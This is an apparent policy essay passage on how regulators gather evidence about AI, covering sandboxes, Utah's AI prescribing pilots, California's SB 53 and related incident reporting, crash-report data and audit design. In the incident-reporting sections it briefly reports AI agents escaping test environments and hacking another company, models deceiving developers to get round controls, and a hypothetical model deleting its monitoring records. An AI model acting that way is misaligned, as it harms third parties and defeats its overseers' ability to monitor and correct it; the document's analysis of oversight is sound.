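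*The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), the FCA's own evaluation of its sandbox and other support for innovators, reports that groups of supported firms got their authorisation about 40% faster than usual, and that about 80% of the firms that had tested successfully were still in business. The second figure leaves out firms whose tests failed. Cornelli and colleagues found that 75% of sandbox firms had survived, against 60% of a matched comparison group.

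These numbers all measure how well firms did. A sandbox could score well on all of them even if the firms' customers lost money, and Cornelli and colleagues thought it too early to measure the effect on consumers. The numbers also don't measure what the FCA learned. The FCA published guidance on cryptoassets and on distributed ledgers, the technology behind them, while firms were testing such products. But it also consulted the industry, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed to the guidance.

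In 2025 Hilary Allen, a law professor, reviewed a decade of financial sandboxes. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) reports that she found limited evidence that benefits to the participating firms led to better regulation in general. It also cites earlier work by Buckley and colleagues, who argue that an innovation hub, an office where firms can ask a regulator for advice, may bring many of the same benefits. A hub doesn't require the regulator to grant waivers or select entrants, so a body that mainly wants to understand what firms are doing might try one first and use a sandbox for questions that only live use can answer.

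### Three stages of checking in Utah

In 2024 Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company that wants to try an AI product. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, one of the office's officials describes this arrangement as a "temporary custom regulated environment" that lasts one to three years. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the office's medical pilots now involve at least four companies: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August.

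Nolla's pilot began in October 2026. Its AI can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

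| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance, patients 1–100 | Wrong product or strength, or a rash that is plainly not acne, before the patient is treated | Rare reactions, facts the patient did not mention, and whether the treatment works |
| Review afterwards, patients 101–500 | Less common mistakes, and errors with types of patient who did not appear earlier | The same hidden facts, and harm that happens before the review |
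| Weekly sample, from patient 501 | A gradual decline, for example after a software update or a change in who uses the service | Single serious errors outside the sample |

The first stage protects patients best, but it may end before anyone knows how their treatment went. Acne treatments commonly take two or three months to work. If 100 people sign up in the first two weeks, the AI will be prescribing without advance approval long before the first patients can report whether their skin has improved. The state could avoid this by requiring the first group's results, as well as a minimum number of patients, before it loosens the checks.

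All three stages also depend on the physician's judgement. Someone who has approved 60 sensible prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next one. The state could test for this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue. Physicians also have roughly the same information as the AI. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the AI may prescribe a retinoid cream, which doctors usually avoid in pregnancy, and the physician may well approve it.

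The state would also need to follow up a sample of the patients the AI turns away. Someone with severe, scarring acne may need tablets that are not on the list, and if the AI simply refuses to prescribe, a review of prescriptions would not show whether that person ever saw a doctor. The state would need to compare the pilot's patients with similar people who visited a doctor as well, because an in-person visit can reveal problems that nobody asked about, such as a suspicious mole.

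Acne creams are a sensible place to start because most mistakes would be mild and reversible. The same three stages would be much too weak for a drug that could kill the 101st patient.

### What Utah has learned from prescription renewals

The older pilot has produced some results. In January 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and the system must refer complex cases to clinicians, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum.

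Published descriptions of the first stage differ. According to the JAMA Health Forum article, physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, they review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The second version is much stricter, because with only 250 patients for 192 drugs, many of the drugs would get one or two reviews, or none.

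*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. Before the trial, Deseret News (2026) had reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The two measures may not be the same, but the difference is a good reason for a regulator to collect its own figures.

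Even 97% agreement is hard to interpret, because every disagreement counts the same, whether the AI sent a patient to a doctor unnecessarily or renewed a drug that had begun to damage the patient's kidneys. The State of Utah has said that the system tended to be too cautious and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. It also found that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair benchmark for the AI's judgement, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share. Yesil adds that agreement shows the AI followed the protocol but does not prove that automated renewals prevent harm over time.

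Fierce Healthcare reports that the physicians who produced the five-month results worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but their employer stood to gain a lot from a high score. Utah has since added outside validation of the company's data.

Utah also removed one drug from the list, clarified who is liable, and tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care. The records had been disputed for some months. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing records, and compared the AI with doctors, who often renew prescriptions with incomplete information themselves. The trial led to changes in its own rules within its first year, which is quick, though the changes apply to one company and outside criticism probably played a part.

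Much of the criticism came from the state's own doctors. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the state signed it. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) says that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the pilot halted. The state replied the next day and kept the pilot running. It later asked the board to help assess the pilots. It would have been better for the state to ask in 2025, when the board could still have influenced which drugs were on the list and what would count as failure.

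Utah also offers a partial example of a sandbox that led to a general law. One of its first agreements, in 2024, was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. The office was also studying AI in mental health more broadly, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that, among other things, requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what companies can do with users' data. The office's research and its discussions with experts and companies probably mattered more here than data from the app, which had seen little use by then. This fits the view of Buckley and colleagues that access to firms and expertise can teach a regulator as much as a formal trial.

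### Two medical regulators

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, including some AI software. In 2024 it opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock and selected five products for the first round. Companies and regulators worked on problems that existing device rules do not handle well, such as how to detect invented statements in an AI-written summary of a scan and how to monitor a product after sale.

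The Airlock relaxes no rules. Much of the testing uses simulations or past data, and a product still needs the normal approval before doctors can rely on it. This makes the Airlock safer than Utah's pilots but less informative about how patients and busy doctors behave. The MHRA published its findings in 2025 and began a larger second round. It also set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which could use the findings when advising on new rules.

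In 2017 the FDA launched a more ambitious pilot, called Pre-Cert, and chose nine companies from more than 100 that were interested, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA normally reviews each medical device, but under Pre-Cert it would first assess the company, including its safety record and testing culture. Companies that did well could then bring software to market with a shorter review or none.

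The FDA could not properly test this idea because it had no legal power to replace the normal review. It had to run the new assessment alongside existing procedures, and few suitable products came forward. In 2018 three senators had asked what legal authority the agency was relying on. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, after five years, and concluded that such a system would need a new law. A legal review at the start might have reached the same conclusion in a few weeks. As with a deferral, a body should check before it starts that the law would let it act on what it learns.

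### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires national sandboxes. A firm that joins one remains liable for any damage it causes to others, but the authority will not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Authorities can suspend a test if they find a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce. At the end, the firm gets a report it can use to speed up the formal check of its product.

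Spain started its sandbox well before the August 2027 deadline. It selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025 and that December published practical guides for complying with the Act. The guides are more useful to other firms than 12 confidential reports would have been, but they explain the law without changing it.

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels a finding must pass through to change EU law. Firms and testers produce evidence at the first level, and national authorities, standards bodies and the EU's AI Office combine it at the second. The third is the European Commission, which alone can start to change the rules. A single firm's result is too weak a signal to reach the Commission, so the second level has to collect many results in a comparable form.

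Comparison is difficult because nobody has agreed how accurate or robust a system must be. Buscemi and colleagues give the example of an engineer and a lawyer who both have to "assess robustness". The engineer looks for a benchmark and a numerical threshold, while the lawyer thinks about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other has done the job. They propose that sandboxes record how participants translated each legal requirement into a test, why they chose a particular threshold, and whether the product passed. If 20 sandboxes kept such records, a standards committee could see which thresholds worked and for which products. Buscemi and colleagues admit that their proposal doesn't help anyone choose the first threshold.

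Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because firms and authorities learn by working out what a vague requirement means in practice. If officials fix the details too early, this learning stops. But the uncertainty is a burden on firms. A sandbox can reduce that burden by protecting participants from fines, though it does not protect firms outside it.

On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that national rules should set clear conditions for entry, liability, confidential information and the route to market after a test. Authorities should have procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. The principles also encourage cross-border sandboxes and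 include guidance on collecting and analysing results.

These principles match most of the steps in a well-designed trial, but they are only a recommendation, so countries can ignore them. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) nevertheless sees the Commission's September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if several countries tested relaxing the same rule and reported the same result. If each country designs its own trial and keeps the details confidential, the Commission will have little evidence for simplifying the rules.

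### Deregulation and favoured firms

Some critics think sandboxes are a way to remove rules without a public debate. The main American dispute is about the SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. It would let AI companies ask the White House's science office for relief from federal regulations that impede their products. A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The agency responsible for the regulation would have a few months to object, and a company whose request was refused could appeal to the White House office.

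The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, published in September 2026, calls this "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Cruz has replied that a sandbox is not a free pass. Companies would have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them, and follow all laws they had not been excused from. His supporters add that many federal regulations predate modern AI and block useful products by accident, and that Congress would receive regular reports on which ones to change.

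The supporters are right that old rules can block a product for no good reason, and Utah's requirement for a doctor to handle every renewal may be such a rule. But the length of the waivers counts against the bill. The FCA's tests took six months, and Doctronic's agreement runs for only a year. After ten years, Congress would find an exemption very hard to end because the company's customers, staff and investors would depend on it. A waiver with a cap, no automatic renewal and a narrow question to answer would meet much of the criticism and still allow the experiment.

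Utah's pilots face a milder version of the same objection. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it would not intervene. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but worries that approving one use of AI quickly leads to a much larger presence than anyone had planned. By October, before the original 12-month trial was over, Utah had gone from renewals to first prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce describes that trial as a way to gather data before making policy. The state may learn something different from the newer pilots, but it would be in a stronger position if it had said beforehand which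 results from the first pilot would justify the next.

The other common complaint is that a regulator helps the firms it selects. The British studies partly support this, since investors seem to have treated entry as a sign of quality. The FCA can answer that firms of any size could apply, and that outsiders benefited too, if Hellmann and colleagues are right about spillovers. Utah states that an agreement is not an endorsement, though patients and investors may not notice the distinction.

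The choice of entrants also limits what the regulator learns. Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) gives the abstract of a study comparing 16 AI-related sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. Regulatory learning was a stated aim of all 16. Yet businesses were the largest group of entrants in every programme that published data on entrants, and no programme was explicitly open to individuals or informal groups. Generative AI lets a few volunteers build a tool that thousands of people use, so a regulator that admits only companies may never see how such tools go wrong.

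When more qualified applicants apply than a sandbox can take, the regulator could draw lots among them. This would guard against accusations of favouritism, and the applicants who lost the draw would form a comparison group. Researchers studying the British sandbox never had one, because the Financial Conduct Authority does not publish the names of the firms it rejects. If the trial goes well, the regulator can relax the same rules for every firm that meets the same conditions.

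## Requiring disclosure and incident reports

A regulator that runs a sandbox learns about the few firms that volunteer for it. A legal duty to disclose test results or report incidents also covers firms that would never apply, and it need not change what any firm may sell.

### When thin evidence is a reason to act

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because many of these rules make firms produce the missing evidence.

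Casper and colleagues do not expect evidence about AI risks to emerge unless developers are required to produce it. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions behind it, so other developers and regulators could not learn from them. Companies also have a legal reason to write little down, since an engineer's email about a design fault can help an opponent in court. A duty to document risks would make them keep records anyway. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would give each company a reason to look for risks at least as hard as the others do.

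They list 15 measures of this kind, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, paying for outside assessments, monitoring use after release, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Casper and colleagues, who criticised an earlier call for evidence-based AI policy, co-written by Rishi Bommasani, as too vague to act on. The report recommends that governments require companies to publish more about their systems, protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and set up a system for reporting harm after release. Outside evaluators need protection because a rigorous test for misuse often means getting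 round a model's safeguards, which most developers' terms of service forbid. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that nobody would ban or sue them for testing in good faith.

Substantive and process rules are harder to separate than the food example suggests. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but a three-month test delays the product just as a temporary ban would. Registering a model, by contrast, places almost no burden on a developer, so Casper and colleagues are probably right to call the downside of that measure negligible.

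### Cost, secrecy and help for attackers

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that critics of the law argued its duties could burden developers and inhibit innovation. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork costs much less than restrictions on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take the most demanding steps on the list. This is a good answer for the largest developers but a weaker one for small developers, and costs also rise if every state requires the same facts in a different form.

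Some also fear that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if the information persuades legislators or judges, and they don't think a democracy needs protection from that evidence.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a description of how a model was trained or tested may be very useful to a competitor. The usual solution is to give the authorities the full version and the public an edited one. In California, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

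A detailed report could also help attackers. If a developer explains which sequence of questions made its model give instructions for a toxin, other people can try the same questions on other models. Software companies handle this problem by telling the affected firms first and publishing the details after the flaw is fixed. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would have to move quickly, and its own files would become a target for thieves. The California Legislature therefore told the receiving agency to restrict some of the most sensitive documents to staff with a specific need to know. Such restrictions also limit what other developers can learn.

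### How California's SB 53 works

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main steps are these:

1. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have most of the duties.
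2. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk and must then follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it would respond to an incident. It must also explain how the company takes account of recognised standards and best practices.
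3. With each new model, the developer publishes a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on it. A large developer adds a summary of its risk assessments.
4. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, these are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
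5. Any frontier developer, large or small, reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
6. The state's attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes it as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists as giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of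 its developer or user.

A critical safety incident can be any of the following:

- harm from one of these catastrophic risks;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or tampering with them, if this leads to death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

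Apart from deception, a developer has nothing to report until somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened.

SB 53 lets companies define good practice. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer with a vague framework can therefore comply more easily than one that makes precise promises.

Nobody routinely checks whether a developer follows its framework, either. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). The law does protect employees who report serious dangers, which may be its most useful check because employees can see what a summary leaves out.

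### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the first version differed markedly from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful". New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and is setting up an office for the law in its Department of Financial Services. California gives whistleblowers more protection.

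Illinois followed in July 2026. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply, according to KPMG. Proposals for this requirement had failed in the other two states.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Three states have similar AI safety laws, which keeps costs down because a developer can use much of the same paperwork for each. OpenAI has endorsed the common approach as the basis of a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But MultiState also finds the three laws' definitions nearly identical. States that copy a definition before anyone has tested it will probably copy its mistakes, which three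 legislatures will then have to correct.

### The first year

The law's main result so far is the published frameworks, which outsiders can hold companies to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, breaking such a promise would have been embarrassing but probably not illegal. The dispute also shows that holding a company to its framework depends heavily on wording the company chose.

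Incident reporting has done less well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. California said the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody had been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The public found out about the hack because OpenAI announced it.

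In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would have covered the July break-in, but they would not cover a model that deletes its own developer's monitoring records, so the state should be careful not to base its next definition too closely on the most recent incident.

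The public has no official figures yet, because the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymous summary of incidents in 2027. A summary with few or no incidents would be little evidence of safety. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, but many of these may not have been reportable.

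In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step towards better evidence. They find that California still needs more organisations that can evaluate models and check companies' claims, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. They also warn that early choices, such as how detailed a framework has to be and which incident reports officials read first, will shape the system for years. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, but the criticisms hardly favour those companies.

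Eight days later, the state government published recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training and after release, widen incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. California therefore took less than 11 months to find the main gap in its law and propose a remedy. Carrying it out will take longer because ordinary California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year and a half after the break-in, unless two thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

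### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has more experience with such reports. In 2021 it had no standard for how safely an automated car must drive and little idea how often such cars crashed. That June it ordered about 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which the automation had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covered driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road, and vehicles that drive themselves.

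A company had one day to report a serious crash, meaning one in which someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a vehicle needed towing. Operators of self-driving vehicles also reported minor crashes every month. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes, including those of self-driving vehicles that cause less than $1,000 of damage. This saves work, but it makes figures from before and after the change hard to compare, because the number of reports can fall without any improvement in safety.

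The first figures, for July 2021 to May 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such a system on American roads, while Honda had about six million. The rates were therefore 3.3 reported crashes per 10,000 Teslas and 0.15 per 10,000 Hondas, a ratio of 22 to 1.

Much of that difference may come from how the companies find out about crashes. Teslas send data to the company automatically, whereas Honda relied heavily on reports from customers. Tesla's drivers may also have used the system for more of each journey. NHTSA could not correct for this because its order did not require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven with the system on.

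Crash counts can mislead when mileage is missing. In an invented example, company A reports 60 crashes and company B reports 10, but A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove one million. A therefore had 3 crashes per million miles and B had 10. Anyone who saw only the counts would investigate A, which had the lower crash rate. Even the rates could mislead if A drove mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and B in city centres. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but a company with a high crash rate would have good reason to withhold its own.

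The order has been more useful for finding particular defects. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's more advanced system after identifying four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which had killed a pedestrian. NHTSA could see that these crashes had something in common without knowing how many miles the system had driven. It also investigated Waymo vehicles that had hit gates and chains, and in May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles.

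Regulators can also use reports to learn whether a remedy works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA asked whether the new software was good enough, partly because it had received reports of 20 more crashes in cars with that software. The recall came about eight years after Autopilot's release in October 2015. The order was only partly responsible for it, since the investigation that led to the recall began with crashes NHTSA already knew about.

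California's AI reports will have the same weakness as NHTSA's counts. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use, but need not report how much people used the model. To calculate rates, a regulator would also have to ask developers for a measure of use, such as the number of conversations or the hours that AI agents worked.

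### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that a product has caused no incidents yet. If each use causes harm with probability p, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

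p ≈ 3/n.

If n uses cause no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. A regulator therefore needs about 30,000 uses without harm to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, and about three million to rule out one in a million. A single incident raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 uses.

By the same formula, if the first 100 patients in Utah's acne trial all did well, the state could rule out only rates of serious harm above about 3%. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet had completed 24 missions by then, a record still compatible with losing about one flight in eight.

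A widely used product can harm many people even if it rarely causes harm. If people use a chatbot 100 million times a day and one use in 10,000 causes harm, it causes harm 10,000 times a day. A developer could easily miss this problem in a test with a few thousand conversations.

The rule also explains why road tests alone could not establish that automated cars were safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used the American road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles as a benchmark. They calculated that a fleet of automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

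The formula rests on assumptions that AI often breaks:

- Someone notices and reports every incident. If people notice only one in ten, the bound is ten times higher, and the regulator needs 300,000 uneventful uses instead of 30,000.
- Uses are independent. If 300 customers each run the same task 100 times, the 30,000 uses may tell the regulator little more than 300 would, and the bound may be closer to 1% than to 0.01%.
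- The product stays the same. When a developer replaces the model, a cautious regulator has to start counting again, at least for harms that the change could affect.
- Future users resemble past ones. Attackers do not, because they look for the rare inputs that cause harm and then repeat them.

A regulator can learn faster by counting near misses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 100 escapes from a test environment harms somebody. If one in 10,000 runs causes harm, then one in 100 runs involves an escape, and about 300 runs without an escape would be enough to rule out an escape rate that high. The regulator has to know roughly how often escapes lead to harm, which it can learn only if developers report escapes that harmed nobody. SB 53's reporting requirements mostly leave these out.

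Firms and their staff have little reason to report their own near misses, so the rules may need to reward reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. AI regulators could make a similar offer for prompt reports of incidents that hurt nobody, while still penalizing concealment.

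### Why reports need checking

In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left out the dragging, which was the most important detail for judging its software. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for the false report. In August 2025 NHTSA also began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

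Competition may make companies' information less reliable. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model a regulator who must decide whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know its likely effects. As more firms compete, the regulator finds it harder to get the information she needs, and firms less often persuade her to approve an innovation. This reverses the economist Kenneth Arrow's famous argument that a monopolist has less reason to innovate, because a new product partly replaces profits it already earns. That same reluctance can make a monopolist's recommendation more credible. A challenger with no existing profits to lose would recommend almost anything, but a company that recommends a new product despite already selling a profitable one has probably found the new one to be good.

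Callander and Li find that better political and market design can ease the problem but not remove it. California does not approve models before release, so their result does not fully apply there. But the leading AI developers are competing closely, which gives each a reason to keep quiet about dangers.

A dispute about Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and had access to the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of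 the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording fit these figures, but it would have fit a speed-up of 1.2 equally well.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An early warning is most useful before the danger is high, so a report that accurately describes current risk can still leave a regulator too little time to prepare.

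The public can't fully check METR's judgement either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing the details might speed up the race that worries people. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe which evidence was missing, which is much better than redacting without saying so. But METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its choice between them.

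METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to it, and another company could refuse. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives only a summary of a company's assessments of internal use. If that summary were worded like the public version of the August report, the state would know less than METR did. The state could avoid this by requiring companies to submit the underlying estimates, with their ranges, and by giving a few cleared experts the right to see the data.

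Illinois has ordered annual audits of AI developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents the objection that the law relies on a profession that does not exist yet. California is trying to build that profession. Moses explains that SB 813 lets the state accredit organisations that verify AI systems, with criteria due by May 2027, while AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and follow independence rules from 2029. Neither California law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor.

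An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI audit requires more judgement than a measurement of smoke, so repeating one would be harder. Still, Illinois could assign auditors in the same way without first deciding what a good AI system looks like.

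A regulator can also estimate how many incidents it never hears about. Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in a year, while customers, journalists and researchers find 20 without its help. If 12 incidents are on both lists, the developer reported 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60%. If it reports 60% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 are on neither list.

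This method assumes that outsiders' discoveries don't affect what the developer reports. But a developer is more likely to report an incident that a customer has already noticed, so the true reporting rate is probably below 60% and the number of hidden incidents above 12. The estimate is even less reliable for models that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders discover almost none of the incidents involving them. For those models, the regulator needs its own access to the records, or employees who can safely tell it what is missing from them.

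## Granting permission on condition that evidence follows

Incident reports can show what has gone wrong with a product, but they rarely show whether it works. That takes a study, and a firm that can already sell its product has little reason to pay for one. Conditional permission gives the firm a reason, because the oversight body that grants early approval or payment also names a study and a date for the results, then uses them to decide whether to confirm, narrow or withdraw the permission. Medical agencies have worked this way for more than 30 years, so we can see how often firms finish the studies and what happens when a product fails.

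### Permission in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues make the economic case for granting AI developers conditional permission. In their model, the regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or only to a limited group of test users. It then uses the test results to permit a full release or order a withdrawal.

The regulator should skip the test if

u − i ≥ (N + χ)e.

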